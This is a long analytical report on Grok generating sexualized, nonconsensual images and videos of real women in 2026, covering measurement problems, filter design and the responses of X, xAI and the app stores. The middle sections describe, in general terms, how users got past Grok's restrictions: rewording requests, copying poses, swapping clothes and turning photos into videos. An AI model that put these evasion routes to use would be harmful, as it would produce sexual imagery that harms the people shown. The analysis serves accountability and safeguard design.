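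The number of sexualized images Grok published had very probably fallen by April, though the journalists had no measured total for that month. AI Forensics had already recorded a steep drop in the share of the account's images that showed people in minimal attire, and both Reuters and NBC News had noticed the account become more restrained in January. In the first days of the year, women had been finding these images in their notifications without looking for them. If Grok had still been publishing thousands an hour in April, journalists would hardly have needed to search to find dozens.

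Grok also refused or ignored many of the public requests that NBC News saw. Outsiders can see these failures because a request made in a thread stays visible even if no picture follows. A refusal suggests that a safeguard worked, but an ignored request is harder to interpret. Since January the account has made pictures only for paying subscribers, so a free user's request could fail whatever it asked for.

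The posts still visible on X may also make Grok look stricter than it was. If X or a user deletes a picture Grok made but the failed requests stay up, someone searching later will find a higher share of failures than actually occurred. Refusals in public threads are also weak evidence of how the private chatbot behaved, since it was still fulfilling most of the Reuters reporters' requests in late January.

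The images NBC News saw were sexualized but not explicit, since none showed nudity. This may not have been an improvement on January, when most of the account's public images were not explicit either.

NBC News also saw no one who appeared to be a minor, but a search this small would probably have found none even if nothing had changed since January. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's January sample, 101 of the 12,995 sexualized images, or about one in 129, seemed to show children. If NBC News had found 60 images and the proportion were the same, the chance of seeing no children among them would be about 63 percent. The real chance was probably higher, because many of the women were established performers and therefore adults.

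### Why dozens of images do not give a rate

Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 images an hour on a single day in January. At that rate, Grok would have made 60 in about half a minute. Comparing that rate with the dozens NBC News found in a month doesn't show that the problem had shrunk tens of thousands of times over.

The figures are not comparable because they come from different methods. Oh analysed what the Grok account itself had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) used a random sample in which every image had the same chance of selection, so its result could be scaled up. NBC News relied on searches, which were likely to find an image if the post contained a word the journalists thought of and very unlikely to find it otherwise. The dozens it found are therefore a minimum, and nobody can estimate a total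 from them without knowing what share of the images the searches caught.

The true number of sexualized images could have been far higher without contradicting anything NBC News reported. In the nine days before the surge, the Grok account published 311,762 images of all kinds, according to Conger and colleagues, or roughly a million a month. Verified users made about 22 percent of the account's images before the paywall. If only they had continued at the earlier pace, the account would have published about 230,000 images a month. If one in a hundred of those was sexualized, that would be about 2,300. These inputs are guesses, so the result is not an estimate for April and only shows that a search could find dozens of sexualized images while missing thousands.

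The search results may also make the decline in volume look larger than it was. NBC News found that some users had reworded their requests to get past the restrictions. X's search depends heavily on the words in a post, so a user who avoids an obvious term to get past Grok's filter may also keep the result away from a journalist who searches for that term. This could explain some of the apparent decline, though it is unlikely to explain most of it.

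The definitions also differ. The Center's total could include pictures of invented people, which NBC News would have had no reason to report. The Center's definition might also have excluded a picture of a woman in an ordinary pose in a skintight superhero suit. If the Center had repeated its January count in April, it could therefore have missed some of the pictures that NBC News reported.

Someone with access to X's data could have made a better estimate fairly easily by repeating the January method with a random sample of everything the Grok account published in March and April. If researchers checked 1,000 images from that sample and found none that were sexualized, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true share was below 0.3 percent.

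Two separate searches would also help. If two journalists each found 50 images and 25 were the same, a standard calculation (50 times 50, divided by 25) would give an estimate of about 100 images. If they had only one image in common, the estimate would be 2,500. The method assumes that every image is equally easy to find, which is untrue on X because both journalists would tend to find the same popular posts. The estimate would therefore probably be too low, but still more informative than a single list.

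### Pop stars and strangers

Many of the women NBC News identified were famous, but this doesn't show that Grok's users mainly targeted famous women, because pictures of pop stars and actors are much easier to find. Users type their names, fans share the pictures, and searches are more likely to return posts with a large audience. A journalist can also recognise a celebrity and be sure the picture shows a real person. When the face is unfamiliar, someone has to find the original photograph first, because the woman might be invented.

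Such a search can miss cases like those women described in January. The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), which carries the Bloomberg story, describes a 23-year-old pre-med student who had posted a picture of herself with her boyfriend at a local bar. On New Year's Day she discovered that two strangers had used Grok to remove him from the picture and put her in progressively less clothing. A journalist would not have known to search for her name. She and her friends reported the images to X and got no response. Bloomberg knew of her case only because she was willing to talk about it.

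Another woman in the story, a costume performer who posts erotica, said some users took her own pictures as permission to sexualize her in ways she had not agreed to. She had posted that she did not consent and had tried blocking the Grok account, but neither worked. Cases like hers are also easy to overlook because someone scrolling through search results could not tell a nonconsensual edit of her from a picture she had chosen to publish.

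Celebrities may really have made up more of the targets by April. Private women may have taken down their photographs or locked their accounts after January, while pictures of film stars are always available. Users may also have become more cautious about replying to a stranger who could complain. Nobody can tell from NBC News's search whether the targets changed, because the search's bias alone would be enough to explain the pattern.

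### What a search of X could not show

NBC News could not see pictures that people made in the Grok tab, the app or the website and kept to themselves, or any that they shared in private messages or on other sites. In January the most explicit material was in these places, and the restrictions gave users a reason to move there because a request in a public thread was now more likely to fail.

After the January promise, AI Forensics looked beyond the account's public replies. Bouchaud reported that Grok could still generate sexualized images of individuals as of 20 January, the date from which xAI's lawyers later said its safeguards had been in place. NBC News could not tell from public posts whether private use had fallen, stayed level or grown since then, even if public images had fallen sharply.

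The review also missed posts that disappeared before the journalists searched, such as those that users deleted or that were lost when X suspended accounts. X then removed posts that NBC News had found, which makes it harder for anyone else to repeat the work.

### The outside experts

NBC News also consulted Oh and four organisations as outside experts: the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the American anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN, and two child-protection bodies, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. All of them know the subject well, but their knowledge of Grok differs.

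Oh and the Center had both measured Grok's output in January. During Oh's 24-hour count, the other top five websites for such material averaged 79 images an hour. Grok's output could therefore have fallen by more than 98 percent and still matched theirs. Nobody has shown that it was at that level in April, but output "well below January" could still have been large.

Oh calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images overall were sexualized, against 65 percent in the Center's sample. The Center sorted its images with an AI tool and reported an F1 score of 95 percent, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that were correct with the share of relevant images the tool caught. An error of a few points would not explain a 20-point gap, so the two probably defined "sexualized" differently or studied different days. A new figure from either would be most useful when compared with the same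 source's January figure.

RAINN works with survivors and can speak with authority about the harm these pictures do, but its published criticism of Grok relies on someone else's testing. *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*, RAINN's response to the August 2025 launch of Grok Imagine's video tool, takes its evidence of what Grok would produce from a reporter at The Verge, who got explicit videos of a famous singer without asking for nudity. The prediction in the title came true within five months, though most of the public abuse in January came through image edits by the Grok account, not the "spicy" video setting. RAINN could not tell from its correct prediction how often Grok was still making such images in April.

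NCMEC runs the American tip line to which technology companies report child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation takes reports from the public and works to get such material removed from the internet. Both can therefore learn of material that would never appear in a search of public posts on X, so they are better placed than NBC News to notice if Grok was still producing sexualized images of children. But a rise or fall in reports would not by itself show a change in Grok's output, because the number of reports also depends on how hard people look and how diligently companies report, and investigators can't always tell which program made an image.

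## How users got past the restrictions and how photos became sexualized videos

By April 2026 Grok mostly refused or ignored public requests to put a woman in a bikini. NBC News Clone's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes*, a republished copy of the NBC News report, describes how some users instead had Grok copy a pose from another picture, swap the clothes in two photos, or turn a photo into a video. All three are everyday uses of image editors and usually harmless, which makes the abuse hard to spot.

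### How a model edits a photo

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to a huge number of captioned pictures, and the model learns to remove it. The model can then make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps, guided by the words of the request. When a user edits a photo, the photo also guides the process. The result keeps most of the original, such as the face and the background, and changes what the user asked to change.

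Other models build a picture piece by piece, predicting each one from the request and the pieces before it. OpenAI (2025) said ChatGPT's image generator worked this way and could take one or more pictures and return a changed one.

With either method, the model can't recover what a photo doesn't show. If a user asks for a woman in a coat to appear in a swimsuit, the model generates a plausible body based on those in its training pictures. The picture shows her face on an invented body, and people who know her may believe it's real.

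xAI advertises combining pictures as a feature of Grok Imagine. Its *Imagine Overview*, a guide for software developers, offered edits that used up to three source pictures, for example to put several subjects in one scene. xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, updated on 17 November 2026, raises the limit to five for edits and to 14 reference pictures for a video. These limits apply to xAI's paid service for developers and may differ from those of the Grok account on X, but they suggest that people who combined pictures to sexualize someone were using the tool much as xAI had designed it.

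### How a photo becomes a video

*Anti-I2V* (2026) explains that in image-to-video, the photo is the first frame and the model generates the rest. Each new frame has to match the earlier ones so that the person's face and clothes stay the same, and the movement has to fit the user's prompt. In a six-second clip at 24 frames a second, the model generates 143 of the 144 frames.

A photo of a woman sitting in a chair doesn't show what she did next, so the model has to generate her movement. It produces movement that fits the user's request and resembles the videos in its training data, and a vague request leaves more of the movement to the model. A clip may therefore be sexual even if the user didn't ask for anything sexual, as with the explicit videos The Verge's reporter got from Grok Imagine in 2025.

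NBC News gives two dated examples, both made from photos of the same actor. In a clip from 12 March, Grok added sexual touching, and in one from 6 April, it gave her a sexual posture. Neither was in the original photos. NBC News mentions no change of clothing in either case.

### Where a company can put its checks

A company can check the words of a request, the pictures a user uploads, and the finished result, and it can also monitor accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the first three checks, plus one that considers the words and uploads together. A prompt filter saves computing power because it can stop a request before the company generates a picture. An output check uses more computing power but has the advantage of examining the picture itself, however the user obtained it.

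OpenAI tested its checks with requests designed to produce forbidden images. The system blocked 89.1 percent of the requests meant to produce sexual content and answered 10.4 percent with a harmless picture. The remaining 0.52 percent produced a forbidden image that a user would have seen, compared with 2.07 percent for the previous version. These percentages match one failure in 193 requests, down from four, so the improvement could easily be chance. OpenAI also used its own rules to decide what counted as a failure, and the card doesn't report how many harmless requests the same checks refused.

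*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, an independent study by Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), tested image editors from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, but not Grok, on 660 pictures paired with nine instructions each. Google's and OpenAI's editors refused harmful instructions far more often than harmful pictures. When the instruction asked for something harmful, Google's editor refused 87.1 percent of the time and OpenAI's 81.6 percent. When the picture was harmful but the instruction was neutral, such as a request to adjust the brightness, the rates fell to 24.2 and 22.4 percent.

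Some of the word filtering also looked crude. OpenAI's editor refused every request that used one of the harmful instructions but allowed a third of those that used another, although moderation software had rated the two instructions equally risky. Yang and colleagues suspect that a single word triggered the refusals.

The image editors did much better with sexual pictures than with most other kinds. OpenAI's editor allowed 14.8 percent of edits to sexual pictures, compared with 60.4 percent of edits to harmless pictures in the same category. The researchers credit more than a decade of work on software that detects nudity and pornography. That software is less useful against the images NBC News found, because none of them showed nudity.

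Alibaba's results show how much blocking can depend on checks outside the model. The version that people can download and run themselves carried out every edit in the test. The online version uses the same underlying model but blocked 61.9 percent of the edits to sexual pictures.

When people can run a model on their own computers, the developer's outside checks no longer protect anyone. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) therefore emphasizes an earlier safeguard, keeping explicit material out of the training data. This would be awkward for xAI, which offered adult content as a feature. It would also do little to stop a model from generating skintight costumes or suggestive poses, which it can learn from ordinary photographs of athletes and dancers.

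Companies can check an account's activity across more than one picture. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to its software for detecting harmful content, suggests using the software's scores to send doubtful requests to a human reviewer or to act against users who repeatedly submit harmful ones. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) recommends limiting how many edits a user can make in a given time and requiring proof of consent for edits that depend on a person's identity.

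Proof of consent is hard to get. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, people who wanted to turn photos of others into videos with Sora, the company's video generator, first had to declare that the people shown had agreed. A declaration won't stop someone willing to lie, but users can't then claim they were never asked about consent, and the company has a clear reason to suspend the account. OpenAI also applied stricter rules to these videos, and even stricter ones when the person looked young.

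### Pose, clothing and movement

In the pose pattern, a user gave Grok a photo of a woman, often a celebrity, and a second picture showing a pose, and asked it to combine the two. The result presented her sexually. Checking the text alone reveals little, because the pose comes from the second picture. Checking each upload separately may not help either, since a photo of a clothed woman and a picture of a pose can both be harmless. Checking the text and both pictures together could predict the result. Checking the output could also catch it, but only if the rules cover posture as well as clothing.

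In the clothing pattern, users asked Grok to swap the outfits in two photos of women, at least one of whom wore something tight or revealing. Here too, the important information is in a picture. A check on uploads could detect the revealing outfit, but the photo might show a performer on stage or an athlete at work, which is fine to upload. The finished picture is much easier to judge because the new clothes are visible. X's January promise covered only clothing, so an output check built to enforce it should have been most likely to catch these images.

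The video pattern is the hardest to stop in advance. The user may upload a single innocent photo with a prompt that doesn't specify the movement, so even a check of the photo and prompt together would have to predict what the model would generate. The company can only be sure by examining the finished clip, including frames after the first, which is just the uploaded photo. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes software that checks frames from the finished video. Such a check could plausibly have caught both of the dated clips, because sexual touching and a sexual posture are usually recognisable in a single frame. A gesture that becomes sexual only through repetition would be harder to detect and would require software that follows movement from frame to frame.

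All three patterns would be easier to catch if the output check compared the result with the original photo. If a woman is fully dressed in the photo and barely dressed in the result, the edit has undressed her, however the request was worded. The comparison would also flag a sexual posture that wasn't in the original. It would not establish consent, but it would detect the change that made the pictures abusive.

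### What the patterns suggest about Grok's safeguards

xAI has not published a full account of how its safeguards work, so any explanation of why these images got through is partly inference. The company told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it filters both requests and results, and gave the example of software that looks for particular words, such as "child". It also uses lists of digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. The lists can catch someone who uploads or shares a known image, but a newly generated picture won't normally be on them.

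Grok may have checked only the words in a request, since requests for bikinis failed while requests that avoided the obvious terms succeeded. The company also told the Canadian office that it was developing and testing a more sophisticated check that would consider a request's context, which suggests the existing filter did not do this well.

But an output check that looked only for nudity, bikinis and underwear would produce much the same pattern, because it would let through a towel, a superhero costume or a woman posed suggestively in her own clothes. In that case, the software could have worked as xAI intended, and the fault would be in the rules it applied.

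This explanation fits the 12 March clip less well, because many policies that allow revealing clothes would still prohibit sexual touching. Grok may have had no output check on videos made this way, checked too few frames, or used a lenient check because it allowed adult content elsewhere. The clip itself does not show which of these happened.

The policy used by *SafeEditor* (2025), a system for repairing unsafe AI images, shows why content rules are easily written too narrowly. It prohibits nudity and sexual acts and, separately, nonconsensual intimate images. Software can look for nudity in an image, but the image doesn't show whether the person consented to it. The policy also bans material meant to arouse, which could cover clothed images but is much vaguer.

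One promising approach is to separate what software detects from what a company forbids. The guardrail in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) first describes a picture in detail and then checks it against a written policy. With such a system, xAI could in principle add posture to its rules without building a new detector for every pose. The description would still have to be accurate, and someone would still have to decide when a dance move becomes sexual.

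### Protecting the photo instead of the editor

Some researchers have tried to protect people without relying on companies like xAI. Their tools make small changes to a photo before its owner posts it, to disrupt later attempts to edit it. *Vid-Freeze* (2025) makes image-to-video models produce a clip in which almost nothing moves. An earlier method distorted the video instead, but often left the person and the intended action recognisable, so the clip could still hurt someone.

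*MIRAGE* (2026) describes a way to protect a photo by altering it so that an editing service's moderation software misclassifies it as forbidden material and refuses to edit it. The protection depends on that error, so a company that made its filters more accurate could unintentionally weaken it.

Protecting photos this way would have done little for the women NBC News identified. As *BlurGuard* (2025) acknowledges, the protection is useless once an unprotected copy of the photo is public, and thousands of unprotected photos of pop stars and actors already are. The person at risk would also have to treat every picture before posting it and persuade her friends to do the same. *BlurGuard* suggests future research on blocking unverified users from using image-editing models. But users still got these pictures from Grok after X restricted the Grok account to paying subscribers, so identifying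 users isn't enough unless the company also acts on what they do.

### The cost of stricter checks

Most automatic checks give a picture a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before the picture is blocked. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes settings that let business customers adjust this threshold for Google's image generator or block pictures of people altogether. A stricter setting stops more abuse, but it also blocks more legitimate requests, such as a swimmer brightening a race photo or a shop changing the background behind a swimsuit.

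Yang and colleagues measured how often image editors refuse harmless edits. On everyday photographs, Google's editor refused 3.6 percent of them and OpenAI's refused 0.7 percent. On harmless pictures with a theme close to something forbidden, their results work out to about 11 percent for Google and 7 percent for OpenAI. Harmless edits to swimwear and gymnastics photos would probably also be refused more often. The study doesn't show how much more often, because the researchers deliberately chose harmless pictures with very low risk scores and left out borderline ones.

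On the same everyday photographs, Google's stricter editor refused 88.8 percent of the harmful instructions and OpenAI's refused 68.5 percent. At these rates, if 1 percent of a million edits were abusive, Google's editor would stop about 2,000 more abusive edits than OpenAI's. It would also wrongly refuse about 29,000 more harmless ones, or 14 for each extra abusive edit it stopped. If half of the million were abusive, it would stop seven extra abusive edits for each extra harmless one it refused.

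The rates come from older models and cover every kind of harmful instruction, so they don't predict how a filter would perform on Grok. But they show that how strict a filter should be depends heavily on how common abuse is. In the last week of December, when about half of the images in AI Forensics' sample showed people in very little clothing, a very strict filter would have been easy to justify. The choice is less obvious when abuse is rare, though even 14 wrongly refused edits may be acceptable, because a person whose edit is refused loses only a little time, while a woman may never get a sexualized video of herself off the internet.

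On 30 April, about two weeks after the NBC News report, PiunikaWeb (2026) described a flood of Reddit posts from people who said Grok was blocking harmless edits of their AI-generated pictures along with explicit ones. A day later, it added that users said adult edits were working again in Grok's Imagine tab. These posts are weak evidence of what xAI changed or why, but they show that a company faces pressure from paying customers when it tightens a filter.

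xAI could avoid some of these refusals by being strict only where the risk is greatest. Comparing the result with the original would spare the swimmer, who wears the same swimsuit before and after the edit. Stricter rules for photos of real people need not affect pictures of invented ones, although software will sometimes confuse the two. X also has information that no image filter can extract from a picture, because it knows which account posted a photo and which account wants to change it. In AI Forensics' sample, the person calling on Grok had almost never written the post above. X could let people edit photos from their own posts fairly freely and apply much stricter rules to everyone else's. Some users would upload a stranger's photo as their own to get around this, but it would stop them from sexualizing a woman in the replies to her own post with a single short request.

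## How X, xAI and Apple responded

On Monday 13 April, the day before NBC News published its findings, xAI asked to review them. By Tuesday most of the posts were gone from X. X almost certainly took them down, since it is unlikely that most of the users behind a month's worth of pictures deleted their own posts within a day of xAI's request.

Removing the posts will have helped the women a little, since strangers could no longer come across them. It did not affect copies that people had already saved, and Grok could still make the same pictures again. The removal also raises the question of why X hadn't acted sooner. NBC News had found the posts with X's own search, and one of the clips dated from 12 March, a month earlier.

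### X's statement

After NBC News published, X posted a short statement, which MacRumors reproduces. X wrote that its rules banned "non-consensual explicit deepfakes" and the use of "our tools" to "undress real people". It listed xAI's safeguards: "continuous monitoring of public usage", real-time analysis of evasion attempts, frequent model updates, prompt filters, and unspecified "additional safeguards". In the statement, X didn't dispute any of the images NBC News found or explain how they got past the safeguards.

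NBC News's two dated clips were made from photos of the same actor, 25 days apart, so xAI had either not noticed this way around its filters or not managed to close it. Analysing evasion in real time sounds like the right response to users who reword their requests, and the safeguards may well have stopped many other attempts, but X gave no figures to judge this by.

The monitoring X described covers only public use, so it excludes the Grok tab, the app and the website, where people can keep their pictures private. X also mentioned prompt filters but not checks on Grok's output. This omission may mean little, because xAI had told the Canadian privacy office that it used both.

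By then, X had also given users a setting to stop Grok from editing their photos. The Verge article *Grok’s sexual deepfakes almost got it banned from Apple’s App Store* (Hart, 2026) calls the setting easy to circumvent.

### From "revealing clothing" to "explicit deepfakes"

In January X said it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Its April statement instead described a rule for users. A rule can exist even if people break it every day, so NBC News's findings don't contradict the April statement in the way they could contradict a claim that Grok no longer makes such pictures.

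The April wording covers more tools than the January editing block, which applied only to the Grok account. "Our tools" includes the app, the website and the Grok tab. But the April wording covers fewer kinds of picture. A picture of a woman in a bikini is not normally explicit, so a ban on explicit deepfakes leaves out most of what people had complained about in January. The ban on undressing may cover some of those pictures, but only if "undress" includes replacing a dress with a bikini and doesn't just mean making someone naked.

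X's mention of consent makes sense, because xAI doesn't object to explicit images as such. Musk has said that Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", much as an R-rated film would, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. That doesn't explain why X's reply no longer mentioned revealing clothing. In March, xAI's lawyers had still claimed worldwide safeguards against pictures of real people in "revealing attire", but NBC News then found such pictures.

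The companies used the word "explicit" again in November, when Virginia and Oregon sued them. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), an Associated Press report, said xAI (by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence) answered that "explicit images of real people made without their consent" had no place on X or in Grok. The repetition suggests that X may not have named the worst category simply to sound firm.

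### Which images broke which wording

The table compares both wordings with the images NBC News described. The January comparison is based on the assumption that the Grok account made the picture, and the April comparison uses the broader sense of "undress".

| What Grok made | January: "revealing clothing such as bikinis" | April: "explicit deepfakes" | April: "undress real people" |
|---|---|---|---|
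| A woman in a towel | Yes | No | Yes |
| A woman in a sports bra | Probably | No | Arguably |
| A woman in a bunny costume | Probably | No | Arguably |
| A woman in a skintight Spider-Woman outfit | Doubtful | No | No |
| A clip that added sexual touching | No | Probably | No |
| A clip that added a sexual posture | No | No | No |

In the easiest case, Grok replaced the woman's clothes with a towel that covers little more than a swimsuit does.

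A sports bra covers about as much as a bikini top. X could reply that women exercise in sports bras in public, and that replacing a T-shirt with one changes the outfit without undressing anyone. I doubt many of the women would accept that argument from a stranger who made the change to sexualize them, but the wording allows it. The usual bunny costume resembles a strapless swimsuit, so much the same applies.

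The Spider-Woman outfit covers most of the body, so it probably falls outside both wordings.

The 12 March clip is the only item that the word "explicit" plausibly covers, because sexual touching can count as a sexual act even when everyone is dressed. The January promise didn't cover that clip, because NBC News mentions no change of clothing. Neither wording covers the 6 April clip, which shows a sexual posture, or still pictures in which Grok copied a pose without changing the clothes.

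X's January post included language broad enough to cover everything in the table. Before describing the technical measures, it declared "zero tolerance" for "unwanted sexual content", a phrase that The Record, a cybersecurity news site, also quotes. A pop star who never agreed to a sexualized video of herself would surely call it unwanted. But the commitment was about what X would tolerate on its network and did not say that Grok would refuse to make such content, so X could say it kept the commitment by removing the posts.

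Hart's article, which appeared the day after NBC News's, casts doubt on even the narrowest reading of X's April statement. Hart reports that cybersecurity sources had used Grok to create explicit images of celebrities and political figures. The sources are unnamed and Hart doesn't say how many images they made, so this is weaker evidence than NBC News's collection. If the sources were right, though, Grok was still producing images that X had just said it prohibited.

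### Three senators write to Apple and Google

NBC News published a second story on 14 April, about what Apple had done in January. In most countries, iPhone owners can install apps only through Apple's App Store, which gives Apple a good deal of power over companies like xAI. Google's Play Store gives it similar but weaker power on Android phones.

On 9 January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until X had dealt with the violations. Neither company immediately answered a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Democratic senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app stores* (2026).

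The senators' case rested partly on the stores' own rules, which prohibit this kind of content. Apple and Google defend their control over apps by claiming that their stores are safer than letting people download software directly. The senators wrote that ignoring Grok would "make a mockery of your moderation practices" and undermine that claim in court. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* notes for comparison that, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, both companies had quickly removed apps that let people lawfully report immigration enforcement.

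On 14 January, the day of X's promise, 28 campaigning organisations made the same demand in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The letter, UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026), argued that the images were a criminal offence and directly violated the Play Store's policy on restricted content.

### What Apple told the senators

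Apple replied to the senators on 30 January but said nothing in public. NBC News obtained the letter, and 9to5Mac quotes it at length.

Apple wrote that it had contacted the teams behind X and Grok after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage. It had found that both apps violated its guidelines and required the developers to produce a plan for better content moderation. The developers submitted an update to Grok, which Apple rejected because the "changes didn't go far enough".

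The developers then submitted new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok "remained out of compliance". It rejected Grok a second time and warned that without further changes "the app could be removed from the App Store". After more exchanges and changes, Apple concluded that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

Apple's separate verdicts on the two apps match what AI Forensics had independently found by 20 January, which was that X had improved but the Grok app and website could still produce far more explicit material.

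It is less clear how much of the improvement Apple caused. MacRumors calls Apple the instigator of xAI's changes, but the quoted passages don't fully support that because they don't date the individual steps. X introduced its paywall and then made its January promise while governments were blocking Grok or opening investigations, and either could have been enough to make X act. Apple's pressure may be the best explanation for the changes to the Grok app, since X's public promise hardly mentioned the app.

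### Approved, but still making the images

Apple must have approved Grok by 30 January, because the letter reports the approval. Days earlier, CBS and Reuters had still obtained sexualized images, CBS from the free Grok app and Reuters from the chatbot.

These tests don't prove that Apple approved a version with the same faults. xAI may have submitted its final changes after CBS and Reuters had finished testing, and Reuters doesn't say whether its reporters used the iPhone app. The evidence from April is better on this point because it comes from well after the approval. Hart could make sexualized images of himself and other consenting adults "with relative ease", and NBC News was finding new sexualized images of women who had almost certainly not consented.

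Apple wrote that X had substantially resolved its violations, but said only that Grok had substantially improved. Leeman's Mediaite article, *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk's Grok From App Store*, describes Grok as having ended up in compliance. Apple does not say that in the quoted part of its letter, and Grok could have improved a great deal since early January while still undressing people in images.

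Nobody outside the companies can check even the weaker claim, because Apple did not publish the requests it tried, the number of failures it found or the level of failure it would accept. Apple may have concentrated on nudity, where Grok could have improved considerably without getting much better at refusing requests for swimwear.

App review is also a poor way to police Grok's images. Reviewers examine one version of an app, but Grok's images come from xAI's servers, where the company can change the model or its filters without sending Apple anything. Grok can also refuse a request and then fulfill it a minute later. Ten refusals in ten tries would be fairly weak evidence that Grok reliably refuses, because if it complied with one request in ten, a reviewer would still see ten refusals about 35 percent of the time.

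### Was Apple right to do this in private?

The best argument for Apple's approach is that xAI changed the Grok app at least twice after Apple rejected it. Removing the app would have been a harsher penalty, but people could have kept using the copies on their phones or gone to Grok's website, which Apple doesn't control. Removal would also have left Apple with less leverage. Social Media Today, a trade publication, said a ban could have ruined X's prospects. That seems exaggerated, since Apple had already cleared the X app when it issued the warning and was threatening only Grok, but losing new iPhone users would still have hurt xAI.

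Apple also had a legal reason for caution. X and xAI were suing it in a US federal court, alleging among other things that it had unfairly delayed Grok's app reviews, which Apple denies. A public removal would have given Musk another complaint to bring to court. This reason concerns Apple's interests and does little to help the women in the pictures.

Hart's main objection is that both apps appear to have stayed in the store the whole time. In Hart's view, these were flagrant violations of rules that Apple often enforces strictly, and Apple profits from having the apps there. Removing X on 9 January would have been too late to stop most of the public posting of these images, which had peaked in the preceding days. The objection is much stronger for the Grok app, because Apple had decided that it broke the rules and rejected two attempts to fix it, but still let people download it.

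Because Apple kept its negotiations secret, parents and other iPhone owners could not know at the time that it considered Grok in breach of its rules, and other developers did not learn where the limit was. Apple also never announced that it had approved an improved Grok, so journalists had no reason to test whether the approval was justified. On 1 April a fourth senator, Jon Ossoff, wrote to Apple to ask how it finds "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and what it does about them. His office's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) cites the January reports about Grok, but the public still did not know that Apple had nearly removed the app.

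On balance, trying a private warning first was defensible, but Apple could have set a short deadline and taken Grok down when the second version failed. Publishing the outcome at the end of January would have been even simpler, because there was no longer a negotiation to protect.

### What Google did

When Hart wrote in mid-April, three months after the senators' letter, Google had not commented publicly on the matter. Apple had put pressure on xAI privately while staying silent in public, and Google may have done the same, but there is no public evidence that it rejected an update or threatened to remove either app. In a similar letter to Google on 1 April, *Letter to Google re Nudify Apps* (2026), Senator Ossoff asked how many such apps the company had identified through its own processes.

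### Campaigners and the app stores after April

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) responded to the NBC News report on 15 April by renewing its call for xAI to stop people from generating sexualized deepfakes, a category that includes every image in the table above. It also called for Grok to stop producing sexually graphic content altogether and to verify users' ages properly. Much of the statement was instead about how one of its researchers had managed to get "Good Rudi", a Grok character for children, to tell a sexually explicit story.

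On 19 May, a coalition of 55 American organisations, led by UltraViolet's sister organisation UltraViolet Action, asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google for offering nudify apps. EPIC (2026), a privacy group in the coalition, called Grok the most infamous example.

Apple tightened its App Store rules in mid-October. Rechsteiner (2026) reported in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*, on the Swiss site macprime, that developers must now prevent and remove nonconsensual intimate images, explicitly including those made with AI, or lose their place in the store. Another rule targets apps that hide such a feature until Apple has approved them, a tactic Apple calls "bait-and-switch" (*Apple updates guidelines to ban nudify apps masquerading as regular apps*, 2026).

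The rule about hidden features hardly applies to Grok, because xAI openly advertised a "spicy" mode. The rule about intimate images could apply, but people could dispute what "intimate" means, as they did with "explicit". Apple could reasonably decide that a picture of a woman in a towel is intimate but one of her in a superhero costume is not.

In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, Sherman (2026), who directs campaigns at UltraViolet, calls Apple's new wording "the floor, not the ceiling" and points out that its existing policies already prohibited nudify apps. The article puts the stores' combined revenue from nudify apps "such as Grok" at $3.9 billion, but people also pay for Grok to do other things. It refers to 3.5 million people sexualized without consent, whereas the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated three million images and did not try to determine consent.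 Sherman's complaint about enforcement doesn't depend on either figure. Both stores still offered Grok when the article appeared on 3 December.

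## Later findings about Grok's safeguards, June to December 2026

Two months after NBC News published its report, the technology magazine WIRED found dozens of sexualized images and videos of real women on Grok's own website. Some showed nudity or sexual acts, which none of NBC News's examples did. The same day, 11 June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had broken the law and had not shown that their newer safeguards worked. Almost no one seems to have published a test of those safeguards since.

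### What WIRED found on Grok's website

WIRED reviewed hundreds of publicly shared links to pictures and videos on Grok's website. According to IBTimes UK, dozens led to highly sexualized images and videos of celebrities and one American politician, made without their consent. Some looked animated or obviously artificial, while others were realistic. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that the material was still online that week and that guides to bypassing xAI's restrictions were circulating publicly.

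The explicit images are harder for X to explain than the ones NBC News found, because X's April ban on "explicit deepfakes" clearly covered nudity but arguably not a woman in a towel. xAI was also hosting the explicit images on its own website, so it could have looked for them there without waiting for someone to post a link on X.

The main weakness of WIRED's evidence is that Grok's website doesn't show when a user made an image. Some of the links had appeared on X only days earlier, but a link posted in June can lead to a video made in January. The review proves that xAI was still hosting these images in June. Grok may have made all of them before the January promise, although that would be surprising.

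One Grok Imagine video on X showed Ashley St. Clair dancing in a bikini. She had been suing xAI since January over earlier images of her, so the company had reason to watch for new ones.

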